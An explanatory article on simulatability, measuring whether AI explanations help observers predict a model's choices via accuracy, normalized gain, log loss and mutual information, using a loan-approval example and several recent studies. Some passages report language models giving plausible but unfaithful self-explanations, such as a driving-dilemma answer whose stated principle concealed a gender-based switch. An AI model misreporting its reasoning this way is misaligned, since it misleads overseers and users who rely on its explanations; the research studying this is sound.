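# Simulatability: testing explanations by whether they predict a model's choices, scored with mutual information and minimum description length

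## What it means to predict a model from its explanation

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict an AI model's choices. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable, use it to test explanations. They give an observer an explanation of the model's behaviour, ask the observer to predict what the model will do, and check whether the predictions are better than those made without the explanation. Predictions can be checked against what the model does, but explanations are hard to check directly. A language model will give fluent reasons for almost any answer, and the reasons alone do not show whether they affected the answer.

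The running example is a lender that uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications based on income, debt payments, number of late payments, age of the applicant's accounts, and postcode. Each decision comes with a short explanation, such as "refused because debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income". A broker who sends applicants to this lender reads some past decisions with their explanations, then guesses the next ones. The lender's model is the *task model*, the model whose choices somebody wants explained. The broker is the *simulator*, a role that another AI model can also fill. The explanation is anything the simulator receives besides the application and the decision, such as a sentence of reasons, a list of the most influential inputs, a few similar cases, or even the model's own parameters. If the broker guesses 70 decisions in 100 correctly without explanations and 82 with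 them, the *simulatability gain* is 12 percentage points.

The broker has to predict the lender's bad decisions too. If the model refuses a nurse with a steady income who would have repaid every instalment, the right guess is "refused". *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) includes this in its definition of the test, which requires people to simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output". Scoring guesses against the correct answer would measure the broker's judgement of credit instead. Even when guesses are scored against the model's decisions, a broker with perfect judgement of credit and no knowledge of the model scores 90 out of 100 if the model decides correctly for 90 applicants in 100. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds that an explanation should account for a model's errors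 as well as its successes, and that using correct answers brings in people's views of what the model ought to do. In the human test reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), participants were told to guess what a "robot" would answer and to ignore their own opinion of the right answer.

Some experiments called simulatability tests measure whether people can tell when a model is right, rather than whether they can predict its output. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, asked people to judge whether a question-answering model's answers were correct. Participants who saw the question and the model's answer were right 58.2 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the model's answers to simpler sub-questions were right 63.5 per cent of the time. In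 the loan office, a broker with this skill could spot which refusals are mistakes. That would help the broker decide when to trust the lender, but the broker could still be unable to predict the model's next decision.

### From running the model to predicting it

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used "simulatability" for a property of the model itself. A model is transparent in this strict sense if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the output in "reasonable" time. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and cited interpretability as a reason. With a dozen inputs, a patient person could work out a score on paper.

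Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, and points out that even the size of the task is ambiguous, since a decision tree may have thousands of branches while any single applicant passes through only ten of them. He concludes that no family of models is inherently interpretable, because a linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough list of rules, is harder to work through than a small neural network. No person could run a modern language model with billions of parameters, whatever explanation comes with it, so Lipton's test cannot rank two explanations of the same model.

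Other work of that period looked at what people could do with an explanation. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) explained complex data by selecting typical examples and "criticism", meaning examples that the typical ones fail to represent. Their stated aim was to help users build better mental models, and they tested the selections in a pilot study with human subjects. A year later Been Kim, the first author of that paper, and Finale Doshi-Velez described two tasks for people with no special expertise. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, as they first described it, a person receives an input, the output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the output to change. The broker, for example,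 would have to say what would get this applicant approved.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual task into the version in general use. They edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's output on the edited version, because collecting and checking people's own edits does not scale. The broker sees a refused application, the refusal and the explanation, then predicts whether the model will still refuse the same application with the debts halved. In the forward task, they also kept the explained examples separate from the ones people had to predict, since an explanation that begins "refused because" reveals the model's output for that example.

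By this point the question had shifted from whether a person could run the model to whether the explanation improved the person's predictions. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives two definitions of interpretability that reflect this shift. The first is how far a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the second is how far a person can consistently predict the model's result. Prediction is much easier to measure. Hase and Bansal justify measuring it by arguing that someone who can predict a model understands why it produces its outputs, though that inference is open to dispute.

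### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two other properties of explanations are easy to confuse with simulatability. *Faithfulness* is agreement between the explanation and the process that produced the model's choice. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often confuse these two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation is the model's real reasoning.

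All of these can differ for a single loan refusal. Suppose a lender's model refuses every applicant from a dozen postcodes and approves everyone else. Of 100 applicants, 30 live in those postcodes, and 27 of them spend over 40 per cent of their income on debt, compared with 5 of the other 70. Here are four explanations the lender might give for one refusal.

| Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? | Does it help the broker predict? |
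|---|---|---|---|
| "Debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income" | No | Yes | Yes, for ordinary applicants |
| "The postcode is on this list" | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| A printout of all the model's parameters | Yes | Nobody can tell | No |
| "The application did not meet our overall standard" | Too vague to be either | Yes | No |

The debt explanation misdescribes the model, even though a broker who believes it predicts 92 of the 100 decisions correctly, against 70 for a broker who guesses "approved" every time. A counterfactual test can expose this if the edit separates debt from postcode. For example, if a refused applicant from a listed postcode has their debts cut to 20 per cent of income, the broker will predict approval, but the model will still refuse.

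Experiments have also found that explanations people find convincing may not help them predict a model's answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. The model said yes and explained that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it is not. Across their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded, the precision of explanations (how often the model's answers matched what people inferred from them) did not correlate with their plausibility. Hase and Bansal had already tested five kinds of explanation on much simpler models and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them in the counterfactual task.

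Polishing the prose does not seem to help either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) identified the sentence in a passage that most influenced a model's answer and reported it in a fixed template. With this explanation, an AI simulator exactly predicted the next answer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 16.9 percentage points more often. When a second language model rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain was 1.7 points. The rewriting may have lost some detail that the simulator could have used, so the experiment does not fully isolate fluency, but it does show that how well written an explanation seems to a reader is a poor guide to its predictive value.

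The relation between simulatability and faithfulness is more contested. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. They observe that earlier work usually tested faithfulness by checking whether any predictor could recover the model's outputs from its explanations. Simulatability also requires the predictor to be a person. By this definition, a printout of the model's parameters is perfectly faithful but barely simulatable. But the debt explanation, which yields 92 correct predictions in 100, would also count as largely faithful.

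Jacovi and Goldberg dispute that conclusion. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. An argument from prediction to process would rely on what they call the *model assumption*, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The loan office example gives a reason to doubt this assumption. The debt rule and the postcode rule agree on 92 applicants in 100, and in a slightly different town they could agree on all of them, in which case no test on those applicants alone could tell the rules apart. This matters in practice because, in the earlier experiments by Hong and Roth, language models' explanations of their own answers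 consistently helped both people and AI judges predict further answers, even though other researchers had given good reasons to doubt that such explanations are faithful.

### Forecasts, surprise and bits

Accuracy measures how often the broker guesses right, but not how sure the broker was. A broker who thinks a refusal slightly more likely than not and a broker who is almost certain of it both write down "refused". In a *probability forecast*, the broker records this confidence by giving each possible decision a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for "refused" and 0.2 for "approved", with the numbers adding up to 1.

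*Log loss* scores such a forecast by the probability *p* that it gave to the decision the model actually made:

log loss = −log₂ *p*

Each prediction receives a penalty in bits, based on the probability the broker gave to the model's actual choice. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 3 bits for 1/8, so each halving of the probability adds a bit. It is zero if the broker gave the actual choice a probability of 1, and infinite if the broker gave it a probability of 0.

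Two brokers with the same accuracy can have very different log losses. Suppose each predicts ten decisions and gets eight right. The cautious broker always assigns probability 0.8 to the favoured decision, which adds 0.32 bits of loss for each correct prediction and 2.32 for each wrong one, for a total of 7.2 bits. The overconfident broker always assigns 0.99. The eight correct predictions add only about 0.1 bits altogether, but the two wrong ones add 6.64 bits each, for a total of 13.4. A broker who knew nothing and assigned 1/2 every time would have a loss of 10 bits.

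*Entropy* is the average log loss of the best possible forecast. If the model refuses a share *q* of applicants and the broker knows nothing else, the entropy is

*H* = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

A model that refuses half its applicants has an entropy of 1 bit per decision, one that refuses 80 per cent has 0.72 bits, and one that refuses everybody has 0 bits. No other forecast has a lower average log loss than *q*, so the broker has no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

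The bits also measure the length of a message. Suppose the lender's head office wants to send the day's decisions to a branch that already holds the applications. In this example, the model approves an application with probability 1/2, refuses it with 1/4, refers it to a human with 1/8, and asks for more documents with 1/8. Head office can encode these decisions as 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the branch can tell where each one ends. The codeword lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 binary digits equal the log losses of the four decisions, and the average length of 1.75 digits equals the entropy.

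This match arises because codewords, like probabilities, divide up a fixed total. Half of all possible strings of binary digits begin with 0, so the codeword 0 uses up half of the available strings. The codeword 10 uses up a quarter. A codeword of *L* digits always takes a share of 2^(−*L*), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Giving one decision a shorter codeword therefore makes the others longer, just as raising one probability lowers the rest. Any forecast can be turned into a code that uses about −log₂ *p* digits for each decision, and any such code implies a forecast, so better forecasts give shorter codes. The total number of bits needed to send the decisions under a given forecaster is the *code length*.

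A single codeword cannot be 0.32 digits long, but arithmetic coding can encode a whole run of decisions as one string, whose length stays within two digits of the summed log losses. This works only if head office and the branch can compute the same forecast before each decision arrives.

The sender and receiver both have the explanation before any decisions are sent. If it raises the probability of the actual decision from 1/4 to 1/2, it saves one bit. Conditional mutual information is the average saving for an ideal forecaster who already has the application. The postcode model described earlier refuses 30 applicants in 100. A forecaster who knows only that rate needs about 88 bits to transmit the 100 decisions. One who has the debt explanation, and knows how often it holds, needs about 38, and one who has the list of postcodes needs none. The debt explanation is false but still saves 50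 bits, so counting bits does not by itself separate prediction from faithfulness. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the right frequencies from the start. In prequential coding, the forecaster has to learn them from the decisions already sent.

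## How a simulation test is run and scored by accuracy

Accuracy and log loss are both calculated from a list of the simulator's predictions alongside the task model's actual choices. To produce this list, an experimenter first runs the task model on a set of inputs and records its choices. In the loan office, that might mean giving the lender's model 200 applications and recording each approval or refusal, including any mistaken ones. The experimenter then obtains an explanation for each choice, written by the task model itself or computed by a separate program. Next, the experimenter runs the task model on the test inputs, the applications whose outcomes the broker will have to predict, and records those choices to check the predictions against. The broker predicts the outcomes once without explanations and once with them, and the difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain.

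| Test | What the broker sees without explanations | What the second run adds |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Past applications with their decisions, then a new application | Explanations of the past decisions |
| Counterfactual | One application, its decision, and a changed version of the application | An explanation of the original decision |

The first run is needed to tell how much of the broker's accuracy came from the explanations. A simulator already knows a good deal about credit, and the original decision is a strong clue to what the model will do with a similar application. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models acting as simulators correctly predicted between 64 and 75 per cent of the task models' two-way choices before they saw any explanation. An accuracy of 80 per cent with explanations could therefore mean a gain of anywhere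 from 5 to 16 points.

The size of the gain also depends on what the first run includes. The simulator usually sees the task model's original answer in both runs. In a side experiment, Mayne and colleagues withheld that answer in the first run and provided it with the explanation in the second. Among six Qwen 3 models, the smallest then showed the largest gain, although it had shown the smallest under the usual procedure. That model gave nearly the same answer to every question, so the simulator could predict most of its answers after seeing just one.

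The gain is also a net figure. If explanations raise the broker's correct predictions from 70 in 100 to 82, the broker may have fixed 12 mistakes and made no new ones, or fixed 20 and made 8 new ones. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the two runs item by item.

### Five methods tested on people

In 2020 Hase and Bansal ran what they described as the first human study to isolate the effect of explanations in this way. They asked 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of small neural networks. The networks' two tasks were to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, based on census records. Some students took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

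In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then reviewed the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them.

Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them, so a student who always gave the correct label would score only 50 per cent. They also chose edits so that half of them changed the model's output, so always predicting "no change" would score 50 per cent too. Students still averaged 63 per cent on reviews and 71 per cent on income records before they saw any explanations.

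The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of explanation. The two columns on the right regroup the same responses by type of test.

| Method | What the student saw | Reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five features, with weights from a simple linear model fitted around the input | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the same output very likely whenever it applies | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
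| Prototype | The most similar known case, and the features that mattered most to the match | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | A series of small edits that ends by flipping the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of the four above | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level: LIME on income records (margin of error ±8.8 points) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (±8.6 points). Both are weak evidence, because among the table's 20 comparisons chance alone would produce one significant result on average. The margins are also so wide that several of the other methods could have had a useful effect that the study was too small to detect.

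By the second run, students in the forward test had read the 16 examples twice, so Hase and Bansal go slightly too far in attributing any improvement to the explanations alone. Some students also said they struggled to remember what they had learned once they could no longer see the examples. A language model avoids both problems because it can make each prediction from a fresh prompt containing all the material.

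The students rated from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", but these ratings did not predict usefulness. On income records, they gave the composite explanations 5.1, second only to LIME's 5.4, yet the composites added only 0.3 points of accuracy. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so ratings and accuracy may still be weakly linked.

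One failure in Hase and Bansal's study shows how much the test depends on the edit. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the Anchor explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version began "A teary film" and ended with "devoid events". The edit had removed the only word in the explanation, so the explanation didn't help predict the model's choice on the new sentence. No real reviewer would write that sentence, and Hase and Bansal concede that the same is true of many of their edits.

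### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues avoided garbled edits by having a language model write the follow-up questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a good follow-up question is whether penguins can fly. A person who accepts the explanation will expect the model to answer yes, and the experimenter can check whether it does.

They used two datasets. One contains yes-or-no questions that need several steps of factual reasoning, and the other asks which of two replies to an online post people would prefer. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote ten follow-ups for the first dataset and six for the second. Annotators then judged whether the explanation logically implied an answer to each follow-up, using common knowledge to fill gaps. If it implied no answer, Chen and colleagues dropped the follow-up. They computed precision on the rest, as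 the share on which the model gave the answer that the explanation implied, and added a second score:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining follow-ups

They measured similarity in several ways, including the share of words that two questions have in common. They measured generality as well as precision because an explanation can be precise but nearly useless. If the explanation for a refusal is that the lender's model refuses teachers aged 43 who live on Mill Road, the broker may predict every such case correctly and learn nothing about anybody else. In the experiments, precision and generality were almost uncorrelated, so neither score can replace the other.

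On the factual questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 per cent when the model reasoned before answering and 84 per cent when it explained its answer afterwards. For GPT-3.5, both figures were about 77 per cent. To check that the score could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made the models argue for the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

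That check shows that explanations can make predictions worse, but not that the normal ones helped, because there was no run without explanations. The task models answered about 76 per cent of the original factual questions correctly. If the follow-ups were about as hard, a well-informed person who ignored the explanations and predicted the correct answer every time might have come close to the average precision of 80 per cent.

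Two features of the design also make explanations hard to compare. The follow-up questions depend on the explanation, so two explanations of the same answer are tested on different questions. And simulators could skip any question when the explanation did not let them infer the model's answer, which removed about four in ten of the factual follow-ups. Hase and Bansal had required a prediction on every input because skipping questions makes narrow explanations look better than they are.

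### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues restored the run without explanations and took their test inputs from real data. They object to several earlier ways of making counterfactuals. Inserting a random word often changes nothing that matters. Changing one feature at a time cannot show how features combine, and it can produce impossible cases, such as a cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. An input too different from the original tests something other than the explanation. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. If the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator has to guess what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation never mentioned.

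They solved this by looking for near neighbours in six existing tables of records, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. They sorted numbers into ranges, so that an age became "between 40 and 50", and turned each record into a short description. The counterfactual for one record was another record from the same table that differed in at most two features. A seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which the paired scenarios had the same types of people in different numbers. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, making 7,000 in all. The correct diagnoses and incomes affected which pairs were chosen, because each neighbourhood had to contain a mix of outcomes, but the scoring used only the task model's own answers.

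Part of the motivation was that an older test had stopped working. In a shorter account of the project, Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe how researchers used to add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and check whether a model that followed the hint admitted it. Newer models rarely follow such hints, so few cases are left to check. By contrast, a model will always respond to relevant changes in a patient's record, however capable it becomes.

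To compare models that are easy to predict with models that are hard to predict, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room there was for improvement. Writing *A* for accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, they define *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) as

NSG = (*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>)

The broker who went from 70 correct predictions in 100 to 82 made 30 mistakes without the explanations and 12 fewer with them, so the NSG is 12/30, or 40 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means the explanations made every prediction correct, zero means they did not change accuracy, and a negative score means they reduced it.

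The normalisation can change which model comes out ahead. Here are two of the models from the experiment:

| Task model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Room for improvement | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.98% | 79.49% | 7.51 points | 28.02 points | 7.51 / 28.02 = 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00% | 81.38% | 7.38 points | 26.00 points | 7.38 / 26.00 = 28.4% |

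Haiku's explanations raised accuracy by more points, but Opus was easier to predict without explanations, and its explanations removed a larger share of the remaining errors. The difference between those shares is too small to mean much, since the margins of error overlap. NSG also magnifies noise when there is little room for improvement, because it divides the gain by that room. If a simulator is already right 98 times in 100, one more correct prediction gives an NSG of 50 per cent.

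Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including leading models of late 2025 such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model explained its own answers. Five language models, four of them also among the 18 task models, acted as simulators. Averaged over the simulators, every task model's explanations improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0 to 36.5 per cent after normalisation. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the lowest normalised score and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest. GPT-5.2 scored 34.7 per cent, so beyond a fairly modest size, larger models did not give more useful explanations.

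A score of 100 per cent was impossible for at least some of these models, because they do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two of them each question many times and calculated the NSG of a simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer. This ceiling was 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B, whose measured NSG was 35.6 per cent, and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, whose measured NSG was 34.9 per cent. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall from 100 per cent, but less than half of it in both cases.

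NSG varied widely by dataset and model. Across all task models, it was 42.8 per cent on the diabetes records and 6.0 per cent on the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas, meaning that predictions of its moral choices were less accurate with its explanations than without them.

Mayne and colleagues also counted cases in which all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation, which they call "highly misleading". Among the ten models they list, the rate ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Its explanation had not mentioned gender.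 The rate probably overstates how often explanations mislead, because it includes cases in which all five simulators would have been wrong without the explanation.

### Explanations from the model and from outside it

If a model's explanations help others predict its behavior, this may be because the explanations draw on information the model has about itself, or because any sensible explanation of the same answer would help. To distinguish these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

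| Task model's family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanations did better than an outside model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. Some of the advantage could come from the hidden reasoning that many of these models write before they answer, but the Gemma 3 models write none and still did better with their own explanations. The advantage is small, since 88 to 95 per cent of the normalised gain remained when an outside model wrote the explanation. An outside model that is told only that another model refused a loan can often produce a reason that also fits the next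 application, especially if the two models learned from similar text. Most of the simulators' gain came from information that an outside model could supply, so a positive NSG alone is weak evidence that a model can report its own reasoning.

Hong and Roth compared the reasons models gave for their own answers with explanations from *feature attribution*, in which a separate program alters parts of a passage, measures how the model's answer changes, and ranks the sentences or words by their influence. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same encyclopedia passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received one question and the task model's answer to it, and had to predict the model's exact answer to the other.

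| Explanation given to the simulator | Gain in exact predictions, in points, across the three models |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The selected evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's reasons, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

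The model's step-by-step reasoning helped most, but a single sentence that the program picked out helped far more than the reasons the model gave after answering. Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning seems to come from what it contains about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama itself. In one published success, the follow-up question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning came close to giving the answer away by noting that the passage did not mention that office.

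Mayne and colleagues found the opposite in their tests of the Qwen 3 family. The short explanations meant for users helped simulators more than the raw reasoning, which was over five times as long. The choice of test inputs probably explains the difference. When two questions concern the same passage, long reasoning about the passage is likely to mention facts needed to answer the second question. The neighbouring patient in a table of medical records comes with a complete description, so the simulator needs to know how the model weighs the facts, and a short statement of the main factors may convey that better.

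### People and machines as simulators

Almost all of these recent results come from machine simulators, because people are slow and expensive. Whether machines can stand in for people depends on the task. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the factual questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and the human annotators, and 0.50 among the annotators themselves. But those annotators had passed an exam and followed detailed rules about what counts as a logical implication.

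Hong and Roth gave people a looser task in their earlier study. Their 28 participants guessed how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no follow-up questions, and a language model's predictions matched theirs much less closely, only about 60 per cent of the time. The explanations raised human accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which is 14 more correct predictions in 700 and could be chance. Machine simulators gained much more, about 30 points for a weaker one and about 15 for a stronger one, averaged over all the explanations in the study. The machines could decline to guess when the material did not seem to settle the answer, so part of their gain may come from declining less often.

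The participants' written reasons help to explain the small gain. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. In other cases the explanation misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct guess.

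The results also depend on which model is the simulator. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent with explanations, while that of Gemini 3 Flash, tested on fewer predictions, rose from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. The difference remains after normalising, with an NSG of 34 per cent for Qwen and 23 per cent for Gemini. The rankings of task models by how useful their explanations were largely matched across simulators, so a ranking is more likely than a score to hold for a different simulator.

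Some of the gain comes from correcting biases in the simulators, so a simulator without those biases would gain less from the same explanations. Without explanations, the five simulators used by Mayne and colleagues predicted changes too often. When the task model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one in 17 to 39 per cent of cases, and explanations cut this to between 12 and 20 per cent. Hong and Roth tested for the opposite bias, repeating the model's original answer, and found that explanations usually reduced that as well.

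### Changes in confidence

Hong and Roth also asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, a large change that the accuracy score, which rose only two percentage points, does not capture.

Scoring by accuracy can miss a useful explanation. Suppose a broker gives "refused" a probability of 0.55, reads the explanation, and raises it to 0.95. If the model does refuse, the log loss falls from 0.86 bits to 0.07. But the broker's guess was "refused" both times, so the simulatability gain is zero.

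Accuracy can also fail to show that explanations made predictions worse. Suppose another broker is right about 62 decisions in 100 both before and after reading the explanations, but gives the favoured decision a probability of 0.6 before and 0.9 after. The average log loss rises from 0.96 bits per decision to 1.36, which is worse than the 1 bit the broker would have lost by assigning 0.5 every time.

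## Measuring an explanation in bits with mutual information

One way to value an explanation is by how much it reduces log loss. Suppose the broker gives a refusal a probability of 0.7 before reading the explanation and 0.9 afterwards. If the decision is a refusal, accuracy is unchanged, but the loss falls by 0.363 bits, from −log₂ 0.7 = 0.515 to −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152.

The saving depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 9/7. With *x* for the application, *e* for the explanation and *y* for the decision, the essay *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* uses Bayes' rule to rewrite that ratio:

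P(*y* | *x*, *e*) / P(*y* | *x*) = P(*e* | *x*, *y*) / P(*e* | *x*)

The right-hand side compares how often the lender would give this explanation when refusing this application with how often it would give it for this application whatever the decision. If the lender ends every letter with "we considered all the information you provided", the ratio is 1 and that sentence saves no bits.

Explanations can also increase the broker's average loss. Suppose they make the broker 99 per cent sure of every guess, but one guess in ten is wrong. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.0145 + 0.1 × 6.644 = 0.677 bits. A broker who ignored the explanations and assigned the actual decision a probability of 0.7 every time would lose only 0.515 bits.

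Of those 0.677 bits, 0.469 would remain if the broker made the same guesses with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9, and the other 0.208 come from overconfidence. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that any predictor's average log loss is the sum of two such parts. The first is the entropy that remains given the information the predictor has. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits lost because the predictor's probabilities differ from the true frequencies, and it is never negative. The explanations were informative enough to bring a well-calibrated broker's loss below 0.515 bits, but overconfidence raised the loss to 0.677.

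### From log loss to mutual information

Mutual information removes the second part by replacing the broker with an ideal observer. This observer knows exactly how often the model makes each choice for every combination of application and explanation, and forecasts those frequencies. Write *X* for the input, *E* for the explanation and *Y* for the model's choice. With the input alone, the ideal observer's average log loss is the conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *X*). With the explanation as well, it is *H*(*Y* | *X*, *E*). The difference is the *conditional mutual information*:

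*I*(*Y*; *E* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *E*)

The same subtraction for an observer who never sees the input gives the plain mutual information:

*I*(*Y*; *E*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *E*)

Neither quantity can be negative, because an ideal observer can always ignore an unhelpful explanation. However, the saving measured for a real broker can be negative.

An experimenter could do the same subtraction with a penalty other than log loss. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) asked which penalties give a sensible answer. They required only that throwing away irrelevant detail about the thing to be predicted must not make the extra information look more valuable.

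Accuracy can break this rule. Suppose a model approves half its applicants, and the lender prints refusals on white or blue paper by coin toss. If the broker only has to predict the decision, an explanation that makes the decision certain raises the best possible accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. If the broker must also predict the colour, the same explanation raises it from 50 to 75 per cent, so ignoring a meaningless colour doubles the gain in accuracy. The explanation saves exactly 1 bit in both cases, since the loss falls from 1 bit to 0 without the colour and from 1.5 bits to 0.5 with it.

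Jiao and colleagues prove that when there are three or more possible choices, only mutual information meets the requirement, apart from a change of units. With only two choices, many other measures also meet it, including the gain in an ideal observer's accuracy. So for a lender that only approves or refuses, the reasons to use bits are that they are sensitive to confidence and linked to code length.

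### With and without the input

*I*(*Y*; *E*) measures how much information the explanation gives about the decision to somebody who has not seen the application, and *I*(*Y*; *E* | *X*) measures how much it adds for somebody who has. The postcode model, which refuses 30 applicants in 100, illustrates how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose one explanation states whether the applicant's debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, and another states whether the postcode is on the list. The table gives the information each carries about the decision, in bits per applicant, depending on what the broker already has.

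| What the broker already has | Debt explanation | Postcode explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall refusal rate | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Whether debts exceed 40 per cent | 0 | 0.38 |
| Whether the postcode is on the list | 0 | 0 |

The first row is *I*(*Y*; *E*), and the other two rows are conditional on one part of the application. Dividing the first row by the entropy of the decisions, 0.88 bits, gives the share of the uncertainty that each explanation removes, which is 57 per cent for debt and 100 per cent for the postcode. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses this normalised score for explanations that highlight the most important words in a prompt. The paper uses these explanations to predict, among other things, which of two supplied passages a language model relied on, so the score measures how well they predict the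 model's behaviour, whether or not its answer was right.

Knowing more of the input can also make an explanation more informative. For example, a model might approve large loans for old customers and small loans for new ones, and refuse all other applications. Suppose half the applicants are old customers and half of each group want large loans. Someone who knows nothing else about the applicant can't predict the decision any better after hearing "this is a large loan", but someone who already knows the applicant is an old customer can then predict it with certainty, a gain of 1 bit.

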